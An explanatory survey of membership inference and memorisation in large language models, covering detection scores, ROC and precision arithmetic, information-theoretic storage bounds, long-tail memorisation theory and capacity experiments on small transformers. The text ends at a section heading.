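# Memorisation and generalisation in large language models: how the size and diversity of training data affect whether a single document can be detected

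## What it means to detect a document in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developer trains it on a corpus that can contain trillions of words and word fragments, and seldom publishes a list of what the corpus contained. Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data by measuring how the model behaves on it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, name the usual motives, which are to detect copyrighted books, personal information and benchmark questions. A benchmark question is a poor test of a model that has trained on the answer.

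Detecting a document relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text slightly better if it trained on that text. It is harder to tell whether the difference is large enough to single out one document, because a model also predicts well many texts it never trained on.

### How training leaves a trace

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and since that product is minute for anything longer than a phrase, researchers take logarithms and average. The result is the loss:

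loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ given x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A loss of 3 nats means that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 5%, taking the geometric mean over the text. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss and so carries the same information.

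Training lowers this number on the corpus by gradient descent. The training program computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of texts (the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. If gₓ is the gradient on a text x and η is the step size, a small step on x alone changes the loss on x by about −η‖gₓ‖², which is never positive, and the loss on another text y by about −η(gₓ · g_y). If y resembles x, the two gradients tend to point the same way, so y also becomes easier to predict, although the program never used it. Real training averages over large batches and rescales the steps, and thousands of later steps on other texts may undo part of the effect on x.

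Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the best possible solution to this training problem would be to store the continuation of every passage in the corpus. On average, large models do not do this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about twelve passes over 40 gigabytes of web text, yet its training loss was only some 10% below its loss on text held back from training. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from GPT-2, some of which appeared on only one web page. A small average gap can include very large gaps for a few passages, so it does not show, as many people had inferred, that large models leak nothing about individual documents.

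### Two reasons for a low loss

A model may have a low loss on a text because the text was in its training corpus, or because the model learned patterns that the text shares with others. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, illustrate the second possibility with a training example that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that assigns high probability to those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply, in which case it would do as well on similar examples that were not in the corpus.

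Morris and colleagues turn the distinction into a quantity. A model's probabilities can serve to compress a text, and the better the prediction, the shorter the code: a text of probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. Take the model under study and a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the data distribution. The unintended memorisation of x is the number of bits that the first model saves beyond what the reference already saves:

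memorised bits(x) = max(0, log₂ p_target(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

If the reference predicts a text as well as the model being tested does, the model's performance on that text counts as generalisation. The true distribution of ordinary text is unknown, so Morris and colleagues use a larger model of the same family, trained on a much wider collection, as the reference. The amount of memorisation measured for any one text depends on that choice. If the reference is weak, some generalisation will be counted as memorisation.

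Models also generalise between documents on the same subject. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted several thousand documents into a real training run and found that related documents they had not inserted also became easier to predict. A physics paper may therefore become more probable only because the corpus contained other physics papers.

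### The membership game

To separate the two explanations, researchers need a setting in which someone knows the right answer. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe it as a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a distribution of texts and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side it picks a text from the training set, a member. On the other it draws a fresh text from the same distribution, a non-member.
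3. The challenger hands over the text and keeps the coin's result secret.
4. The adversary may query the model, and may draw further texts from the distribution, before guessing "member" or "non-member".

The literature speaks of adversaries and attacks throughout, though an author checking on her own novel is hardly attacking anyone.

The words "the same distribution" in the second step matter because if members and non-members differ in anything besides membership, a score can separate them without measuring whether the model trained on them. For example, if every member is older than every non-member, a score can separate them by age alone. Membership in the game is also literal, so a copy with a few words changed is a non-member, however much of its wording the model trained on.

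Nearly every method computes a score from the model's behaviour on the text and classifies the text as a "member" of the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. Most scores require the probability the model assigns to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with published weights, and some commercial interfaces supply them.

In statistical theory, the best test at any permitted rate of false alarms compares the probability of the observation if the model was trained on the text with its probability if the model was not. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) estimates both probabilities from many specially trained models. Simpler scores use only one or two models.

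### The simple scores

Let ℓₜ be the log probability that the model gives to the t-th token. For each of the four scores below, a higher value suggests membership.

| Score | Formula | What it tries to correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | (1/T) × Σ ℓₜ, the loss with its sign reversed | nothing |
| Compressed size | Σ ℓₜ ÷ size of the text after zlib compression | repetitive text |
| Min-K% | mean of the lowest K% of the ℓₜ | tokens that any model would predict |
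| Reference | (1/T) × Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ under the reference model) | the general difficulty of the text |

Plain loss is a flawed score because some texts are easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to repetitions of "I love you". Zlib, a common file-compression program, reduces such repetition to almost nothing, so dividing the loss by the compressed size moves these texts down the ranking. To compare the scores, they let GPT-2 generate text freely, ranked the output, and inspected 100 high-ranking samples for each score. They found 9 samples of memorised text when ranking by perplexity alone and 59 with the zlib correction. These samples were generated by the model, not drawn from the documents of a fair membership game.

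Shi and colleagues proposed Min-K%, which starts from the hypothesis that an unfamiliar text will usually contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a training text is less likely to. They found that K = 20 worked best. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss is 1.45 nats, and the Min-20% score is −3.91, the log-probability of the third token, which alone makes up the lowest fifth. If training on the text had raised only that token's probability, to 0.05, the loss would fall by 0.18, whereas the Min-20% score would rise by 0.92. This larger change helps detection only if training acts mostly on the improbable tokens, and if those tokens' log-probabilities do not vary just as much among texts that the model never trained on.

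The reference score corrects for how hard a text is to predict by subtracting a second model's score on the same text. If both models predict a legal boilerplate clause equally well, the difference is zero. But the reference model must not have trained on the text being tested. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, say that a good reference model would have trained on data from the same distribution as the target's, with little overlap between the two datasets. That is hard to arrange when every developer collects most of the public web. If the reference model also trained on the disputed text, the subtraction removes part of the trace that the test is meant to detect.

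The neighbourhood score compares the loss on a text with the average loss on slightly altered copies of it. Min-K%++ first rescales each token's log-probability using the mean and standard deviation of log-probabilities under the model's predicted distribution at that position. These and other reference-free attacks use only the target model, so they must estimate indirectly how hard the text would have been to predict if the model had not been trained on it.

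### A shift can be certain on average and useless for one text

Each threshold gives a true-positive rate, the share of members that the test catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and plotting one against the other for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) defines it the same way for medical tests, with patients and healthy people in place of members and non-members. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

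Suppose that both groups of scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation, and that the members' curve sits a little to the right. Subtract the score of a random non-member from that of a random member. The difference is again normal, its mean is the shift between the curves, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of either curve. The chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(shift / (√2 × standard deviation))

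where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the general version, in which the two spreads may differ. The true-positive rate follows just as quickly. To flag only 1% of non-members, the threshold must stand 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and the share of members beyond it is Φ(shift / standard deviation − 2.33). This is a special case of the ROC formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*.

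| Shift, in standard deviations | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

With the shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the first row, if we scored 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 0.014 standard deviations. The shift would be seven standard errors from zero, leaving no reasonable doubt that training had an effect. But a single text would still be hard to classify, because the two curves overlap almost completely. The test catches 1.3% of members, whereas flagging texts at random would catch 1%. Scoring more texts would make the estimate of the average difference more precise but wouldn't reduce the overlap.

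Banaei and colleagues arranged documents in matched pairs and trained a model on one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They then compared it with a second model that had not trained on the chosen documents. Over 4,832 pairs, one exposure raised the log-probability of the chosen document, relative to its partner, by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation across pairs of 0.0309. That average is 40 standard deviations from zero in the distribution of averages that the coin flips alone would produce. When documents were scored one at a time, with the second model as reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the test identified 3.8% of members (documents the model had trained on) at a 1% false positive rate. If the scores of members and non-members followed normal distributions with equal variance, the same AUC would give nearly 10%. The actual rate was lower partly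 because kinds of document differ, and one kind with high-scoring non-members can raise the threshold for all the others.

Another reason to distrust AUC as a summary, given by Carlini and colleagues in their 2021 paper, is that it averages over false-positive rates nobody would tolerate. They tested the loss score on an image classifier and found it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the score rates as most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time. The score was very good at identifying non-members, but that is seldom the goal. They ask researchers to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

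An attack can also perform poorly on average and still reliably detect particular documents. If it identifies one training-set member in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, its AUC is barely above one half, yet that one member is fully exposed. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Aerni and others in which, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected the most exposed data point in 99.9% of trials, compared with an average of 4% across the population.

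### How common members are

Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, most of the documents it flags can be ones that were not in the training data. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training data, and that a test flags 10% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 100 documents correctly and 990 incorrectly, so about one in eleven of the flagged documents was in the training data.

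The share of correct flags, or precision, depends on the prevalence π of members among the candidates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If half the candidates were members, the same test would be right 91% of the time. To reach 90% precision in the original pool while still catching 100 members, the test could afford only about 11 false alarms among 99,000 non-members, a false-positive rate near 0.01%. For their own test, Banaei and colleagues calculate a precision of 79% when half the candidates are members, 17% when one in twenty is, and 0.8% when one in five hundred is.

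The same calculation applies to a dispute over one document, but the prior probability of membership replaces prevalence because there is no pool of candidates. A flag from the test in the example multiplies the odds of membership by ten (the 10% true positive rate divided by the 1% false positive rate). Someone who started with odds of 1 to 99 ends at about 1 to 10, and someone who already had good grounds for suspicion ends close to certain.

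### Detecting a text and extracting it

Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a training text word for word, or nearly so. People often confuse it with membership inference, but it is a much more dramatic demonstration than a difference in the second decimal place of a loss. Duan and colleagues note that the two procedures start from different knowledge. Membership inference needs the full candidate text and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the model was trained on it. Extraction needs a long enough opening passage as a prompt, and then a way to check that the output is real training text.

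Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which is a property of its outputs. A model will not reproduce all of its memorised text on request. A match between an output and a training text is evidence of memorisation only if it is long, and Cooper gives the field's customary minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Length matters because short matches can easily occur by chance. If a model predicts a passage with a loss of 3 nats per token, the probability that it will produce 50 particular tokens by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁵, whereas a five-token stock phrase at half a nat per token will appear about one time in twelve. Even a long match is not evidence of memorisation if the prompt contained the text, since a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will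 repeat it. Morris and colleagues add that suitable prompting can make a model output almost any string, and that a model can add two numbers correctly without having trained on that sum.

"Memorised" means different things in these literatures. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), written for lawyers, counts a specific training text as memorised only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. It distinguishes extraction, where a user sets out to obtain the copy, from regurgitation, where the model outputs the copy whatever the user intended. The measure in bits counts any amount of memorisation, however small. At 0.0221 nats per token, one exposure leaves a trace of about 22 nats, or 32 bits, in a document of 1,000 tokens. If the document would otherwise have a loss of 3 nats per token, the model would need another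 3,000 nats to recite all of it, and the trace supplies less than 1% of that. A document can therefore be detectable in principle but far from extractable, so a failure to extract it is poor evidence that it was absent from the training data.

### Size, repetition and variety

The claim that membership is harder to test in a model trained on "more data" is ambiguous, because "more data" can mean more passes over the same documents, more documents, or more varied ones. A developer might have one million court rulings averaging 1,000 tokens each, one billion tokens in all, and want to train on ten billion. The developer could make ten passes over these rulings, or add nine million documents of the same average length and make a single pass. The added documents could be other rulings, or a mix of recipes, physics papers and forum posts. All three runs process the same number of tokens. The first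 has a tenth as many distinct documents as the others and repeats each one ten times. The other two use each document once and differ only in variety.

Theory and experiment both treat these separately. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical bound on how far a model's outputs on a training text can differ from its outputs on an unseen one. The bound is proportional to how often the text occurs and to the learning rate (the step length η above), and inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. Duan and colleagues examine separately how the amount of training data, the number of passes over it, and the overlap in wording between members and non-members affect detection.

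The phrase "it appeared only once" could refer to one document, one occurrence or one exposure during training, and only exposures change the model's parameters. To judge how rare a memorised string was, Carlini and colleagues counted the distinct documents that contained it, so a string repeated many times on one web page counted once. GPT-2's developers removed duplicate documents from its corpus but then trained the model on that corpus about twelve times, so even a string that occurred once had about twelve exposures.

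Variety has no single accepted measure. When a corpus contains many similar rulings, the gradient steps on those rulings lower the loss on a given ruling whether or not it was in the corpus, so including it lowers the loss by less. A varied corpus provides fewer such steps, but training on it also fits the same parameters to unrelated material. Two released models usually differ in size, repetition and variety at once, so a difference in how well their training documents can be detected is not enough to show which property caused it.

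## Why theory expects the trace of one document to shrink, with exceptions

A model's fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. If the corpus grows and the model does not, more documents share the same storage, so on average each must leave a smaller trace. This is the simplest theoretical reason to expect single documents to be harder to detect in larger corpora. The argument is sound, but only for averages, and work on rare data gives reason to expect exceptions.

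### The storage bound

Morris and colleagues state the argument with a quantity that Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, had used for learning algorithms in general. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about something. Imagine an observer who knows the true distribution P of texts perfectly but has not seen the training set X. Her uncertainty about X is H(X | P). She then inspects the trained model M, and her uncertainty falls to H(X | P, M). The drop is the unintended memorisation of the training set:

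I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | P, M)

Information theorists call this conditional mutual information. It excludes what the model learned about language in general, because the observer already knew the distribution. The difference in code length between a model and its reference model is a practical estimate of this quantity for one text.

Now let the training set consist of n documents X₁ … Xₙ, drawn independently from P. Morris and colleagues prove that

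Σ I(Xᵢ; M | P) ≤ I(X; M | P) ≤ H(M)

The right-hand inequality holds because a model cannot carry more information than a full description of it contains. The left-hand inequality, called super-additivity, holds because the documents are independent. A model can hold information about a combination of documents that it does not hold about any of them separately. For example, if two documents were each one coin flip and the model stored only whether they matched, it would hold one bit about the pair and none about either flip alone.

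Let C be the model's capacity, the most information about its training data that it can store. Dividing by n gives

average memorisation per document ≤ C / n

Doubling the number of training documents halves the maximum number of bits a model can store per document, on average. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure they measured on small models, it could store 29 billion bits. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 15 billion of them, and the model could store at most 1.9 bits per document on average.

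An average of 1.3 nats per document can still be enough to detect. An adversary's advantage in the membership game is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the advantage of any test on a randomly chosen document to √(m/2), where m is the average memorisation in nats. Here the limit is 0.82, which rules out very little. To lower it to 0.1, the developer would have to train the same model on about 66 times as many documents. The storage bound predicts the direction of the trend, but at this ratio of data to parameters it does not prove that detection must fail.

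The bound also does not limit the trace of any particular document. At a loss of 3 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 4,300 bits. The model in the example could store more than six million such texts in full and nothing about the other 99.96% of its corpus, and the average would still satisfy the bound.

The proof also requires the documents to be independent, which copies are not. If a corpus contains the same press release a hundred times, the model can store it once, but the sum on the left counts it a hundred times and can therefore exceed the capacity.

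Since capacity is in the numerator, a larger model has a higher ceiling, though the actual trace may not grow with it. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) prove in *Parameters or Privacy* that vulnerability to membership inference rises with the number of parameters in one simple case, linear regression on normally distributed data with more parameters than training examples. In the same setting, vulnerability also rises with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights that people usually add to curb overfitting.

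### The gap between training loss and test loss

Another argument starts from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on fresh data from the same distribution. The difference in average loss is the generalisation gap, and more training data usually narrows it. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) connects this gap to membership inference through a simple attack.

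Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum B. The adversary computes the model's loss on the text and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Its advantage is the rate at which it gives this answer for non-members minus the rate at which it gives it for members. Each rate is an average loss divided by B, so

advantage = (mean loss on non-members − mean loss on members) / B = generalisation gap / B

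Suppose a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If it labels 95% of its training images and 75% of new ones correctly, the attack's advantage is 0.20, and the attack is right 60% of the time on an even mix of training and new images. Halving the gap between the two accuracies would halve the advantage.

The log loss of a language model has no maximum, but an attacker can cap it, for example by treating every loss above 10 nats per token as 10. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, one exposure had an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token. With a gap of that size, the attack would have an advantage of about 0.002, hardly better than guessing. Their test, which used a reference model, did far better. The theorem gives the exact success of one crude attack but does not limit how well other attacks can do.

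An adversary who knows how the errors are distributed can do better. Yeom and colleagues calculate the advantage for regression models whose errors are normally distributed around zero. An adversary who knows the standard deviation of the errors on training data and on unseen data has an advantage of 0.32 if the second is twice the first, and about 0.05 if it is only 1.1 times the first.

A small average gap can also hide large effects on a few documents, as with GPT-2. Suppose that training lowered the loss by 3 nats per token on one document in a thousand and left the rest unchanged. The average gap would be 0.003 nats per token, but the affected documents would be very easy to pick out. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) therefore tested only outlying records that were likely to have a unique influence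 on the model. They identified training records even when the models behaved much the same on training and test data.

Yeom and colleagues also prove that membership inference can succeed without overfitting. They imagine a dishonest developer who uses a secret key to scramble each training example into a new input and makes the model give a prearranged answer to it. The model behaves as before on ordinary inputs, so its generalisation gap barely changes, but anyone with the key can check membership almost without error. Nobody thinks ordinary training does this, but the construction rules out any general theorem that a small gap makes every document safe from membership inference.

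A guarantee that covers every attack requires a change to the training. Under differential privacy, the developer adds enough randomness that replacing one example changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e^ε. Yeom and colleagues show that an attacker's advantage is then at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 when ε is 0.1. Models trained this way have tended to be less accurate, and there is a theoretical explanation for some of the loss.

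### Why rare examples may have to leave a trace

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some kinds of data a learning algorithm must memorise to come close to the best possible accuracy. The argument concerns classification, where a model assigns a label to each input. The data form many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and the algorithm is not given their frequencies in advance. It also cannot predict a subpopulation's label well without an example from that subpopulation.

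Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of example i by training with and without that example:

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

The average of this quantity over the training set equals the generalisation gap, apart from a negligible correction. It therefore also equals the advantage of Yeom and colleagues' attack on a classifier.

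A small mixture, adapted from one of Feldman's, shows why memorising can pay. Let there be two equally likely labels, 1,000 training examples, and two groups of subpopulations that each make up half of the data:

- 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand
- 500,000 very rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million

On average, about 684 of the 1,000 examples will be singletons, the only ones of their kind in the training set. About 184 come from uncommon subpopulations and 500 from very rare ones. Fitting the label of one uncommon singleton lets the model correctly label 0.1% of future data that it would otherwise have to guess. Fitting all 184 lowers its error rate by 9.2 percentage points, while fitting the 500 very rare ones lowers it by 0.025 points.

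Each singleton appears exactly once, and nothing in the training set indicates which of the two groups it belongs to, so the algorithm cannot pick out the 500 and ignore them. It has to fit every singleton to gain the 9.2 points, and most of what it memorises is useless.

Feldman's theorem makes this general:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

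Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has supplied exactly one example. In the mixture it is 0.00027. A model that guesses on the singletons gets 342 of them wrong, and multiplying 342 by 0.00027 gives the 9.2 points again. Feldman also calculates a case with 50,000 examples, 50,000 subpopulations and ten classes, in which frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i). About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and a model that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 points above the achievable 15%.

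The argument holds only if some subpopulations have frequencies of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If every subpopulation is either well represented or far rarer than that, τ₁ is tiny and the algorithm can ignore singletons with almost no increase in error. Having many rare subpopulations does not make memorisation worthwhile unless some are common enough to appear again.

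In another calculation with ten classes and Zipf frequencies, Feldman caps label memorisation at one half and varies the amount and the variety of the data separately:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error due to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

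With the variety fixed, more examples make memorisation less valuable. With the number of examples fixed, more subpopulations make it more valuable.

Some evidence suggests that real data behave like this, at least for images. Feldman reports that, in later work with Chiyuan Zhang on standard image collections, removing the memorised examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy. They also found pairs of unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's accuracy on the second depended on having trained on the first. The theory assumes that fitting one example changes predictions across its subpopulation in this way. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

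### From labels to whole texts

Brown and colleagues prove that in some tasks a model has to memorise nearly everything about the singletons, not just their labels. Where this isn't required, a model might keep almost nothing about a singleton except its label, which can be a single bit.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name and a prefix of its string, of random length, with some bits flipped at random. At test time the model receives another noisy prefix and has to predict the next bit.

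Suppose the training set contains only one example from that subpopulation. The test could cover any position, so the model needs every bit of the example. Without a second example for comparison, it cannot identify the flipped bits, so its best prediction at each position is the bit in the training example. A near-optimal model will therefore reproduce the example, including its errors. These errors count as unintended memorisation because they are not part of the general distribution, and an observer who knew every reference string would still learn about them from the model.

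If n examples fall evenly at random on n subpopulations, about 37% of them (a share of 1/e) are singletons. Brown and colleagues prove that as a model's error approaches the optimum, the model must contain almost all the information about these singletons that the distribution does not supply. The leading term is

(n / e) × (d + 1)/2 × h

where h is the entropy of one possible flip. For 1,000 examples, strings of 1,000 bits and a 10% chance of a flip, that comes to about 86,000 bits. It grows in proportion to n × d, like the training set itself, and it holds for every learning algorithm.

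A theorem about information does not show that anyone could extract it. But in a related task with synthetic data, Brown and colleagues recovered, on average, over 97% of the singletons' bits by querying simple classifiers.

The result depends on how large the training set is relative to the number of subpopulations. If there are N equally common subpopulations, the share of training examples that are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation, falls from 37% at N examples to about 14% at 2N. Once the training set has on the order of N log N examples, there are probably no singletons left. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate how much memorisation is still necessary when a few similar examples are available.

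In these tasks the model has to recognise new members of a cluster after training on k examples of it, each with d coordinates. Members of a cluster resemble each other only weakly, so most of what the model stores about one does not apply to another. If a fraction ρ of the stored information carries over to a new member, and recognising that member takes roughly one bit, the model has to store about 1/ρ bits. With a single example, ρ is on the order of 1/d, so the model has to store about d bits. With more examples, it becomes clearer what the members have in common, and ρ rises.

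For clusters that follow a normal distribution, the required memorisation falls as d/k. For clusters defined by a few fixed coordinates, with the others random, it falls much faster, as d/4ᵏ. If d = 10,000 and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, a lone example from a normal cluster requires about 10,000 bits of memorisation. Ten examples together require about 1,000 bits, which by super-additivity means at most 100 bits each on average. With fixed coordinates, three examples together require only about 156 bits. When the data contain many clusters, those with fewer examples contribute more to the memorisation needed for accuracy.

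Feldman and colleagues argue that this is relevant to language models because these models are in effect classifiers that choose the next token, and they represent similar contexts as nearby points. Rare contexts then form small clusters. This makes the comparison plausible, though real contexts may not form clusters as tidy as those in the proofs.

These results set a minimum on what an accurate model must store, while the storage bound sets a maximum on what any model can store. With enough data, the minimum exceeds the maximum. If 1% of the 15 billion documents in the earlier example were singletons, a model that used its whole capacity on them could store at most 192 bits about each on average, while each text contains about 4,300 bits. If accuracy required more than 192 bits per singleton, the model would have to fall short of the optimum on rare material. None of these theorems determines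 which rare documents would still leave a strong trace.

### What follows for size and variety

Theory makes a firm prediction about how size affects the average document. If the model is fixed and the documents are independent, the ceiling on how much the model can store about each document, on average, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of documents. The effect of variety is harder to predict because the storage bound has no term for it. The ceiling is the same for ten million court rulings as for one million rulings and nine million assorted documents.

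The nine million additional rulings would weaken the trace of any one ruling because they are similar to it, though the names and sums of money in it would still be hard to guess. Recipes and forum posts would do little to make a ruling more predictable. Some of them might also be the only documents of their kind, and memorisation is most valuable for such documents, according to Feldman and to Brown and colleagues.

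But the effect of variety depends on which document is in dispute. If it is a physics paper, a mixed corpus may contain similar papers, while a corpus of rulings does not. Variety can therefore weaken the trace of one document while adding others that resemble nothing else in the corpus. Theory alone does not give the net effect, so it has to be measured in experiments that vary the mix of documents.

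### What changes when a model trains in a single pass

Developers often train large language models on most of their corpus only once, and several of the assumptions above then fail or weaken. Pages in any web corpus are not independent, because they quote and copy one another. Brown and colleagues also assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker versions of their result to hold without this assumption.

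The assumption of near-optimal accuracy is even more doubtful. The lower bounds apply only to algorithms that extract almost all the predictive value in their training set. Training with one gradient step per document may leave much of that value unused, and then the theorems do not imply that the model memorised anything.

The storage bound holds for any training procedure, but the actual trace of a document may be far below it. Morris and colleagues estimated capacity by training small models on the same data many times, until the models stored as much as they could. A single pass gives a model much less opportunity to fill its capacity with details of individual texts.

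Yeom and colleagues' formula still holds for a capped loss, but a developer can easily mismeasure the gap between training and test loss. In a single pass over the data, the training program normally records the loss on each batch before updating the parameters on it. The model has not yet learned from those documents, so the recorded training loss is effectively a test loss, and the gap appears to be zero however much the model later retains. To find the true gap, the developer has to run the finished model on its training documents again.

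None of these formulas includes a document's position in the training order. In a single pass, the model may train on one document just before training ends and on another hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. Each later step could overwrite the earlier document's trace.

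## Small models trained from scratch on datasets of known size

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know every text in its training set and can enlarge the set without changing the model's design. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated how much such a model can store, then tracked how memorisation and detection changed as the data outgrew that capacity.

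### Capacity measured on random tokens

On ordinary text, any estimate of memorisation depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with text that has no patterns to learn. They built 64-token sequences by drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Training on some of these sequences doesn't help a model predict others, so it can do no better on unseen tokens than to give each possible token a probability of 1/2,048. A model that does better than this on its training sequences must have stored something about them.

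Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. For n training sequences,

stored bits = 704 × n − Σ (−log₂ p(xᵢ))

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence i. The first term is the length of the shortest code for the data without the model, and the second is the length with the model's help. If the model predicts every token with certainty, the second term is zero and the model has stored the whole set.

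A small training set can't reveal the capacity, because a model cannot store more than the set contains. Morris and colleagues therefore trained the same design on larger and larger sets. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off, and further sequences did not raise it. The height of this plateau was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each. A model with one million parameters would then store 3.6 million bits, which gives the following averages:

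| Training sequences | Bits in the training set | Stored bits per sequence | Loss, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4 million | 704 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 14 million | 180 | 8.2 |
| 200,000 | 141 million | 18 | 10.7 |

In the last row, the model predicts its training data barely better than new random tokens, which have a loss of 11. It still stores its full capacity of 3.6 million bits, but spread over many more sequences.

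The model appears to use only 3.6 bits of each 16-bit parameter. Morris and colleagues also trained in 32-bit format to test whether finer precision would help. Doubling the memory raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. These figures measure how much information gradient descent stored in the model. Another method of setting the parameters might store more, and the only certain limit is the size of the file that holds them.

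Later experiments suggest that the number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the same measure to adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model fixed. Adapters on a model with 2.2 million parameters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), very small transformers had to memorise random labels instead of random sequences. Their capacity again grew roughly in proportion to model size, but the fitted slope was much lower, at 0.78 bits per parameter.

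### The storage budget of a large model

Dividing the capacity by the number of training tokens gives a budget per token. It depends only on the bits per parameter and on how many tokens the developer uses for each parameter:

bits per token = 3.6 / (training tokens / parameters)

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Its memorisation capacity averages about 2 bits per 1,000-token document, or 0.002 bits per token. If the developer had trained the same model on 15 billion tokens, a thousandth as many, the capacity would have been 1.9 bits per token. That is nearly half the information in typical text, assuming a loss of 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token.

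The uncertainty about how many bits each parameter can store matters less than this ratio. The average capacity available for the 1,000-token document would be 0.4 bits at 0.78 bits per parameter, and 8.5 bits if every bit of a 16-bit parameter were usable. A model can store far more than the average for particular documents.

### From random tokens to web text

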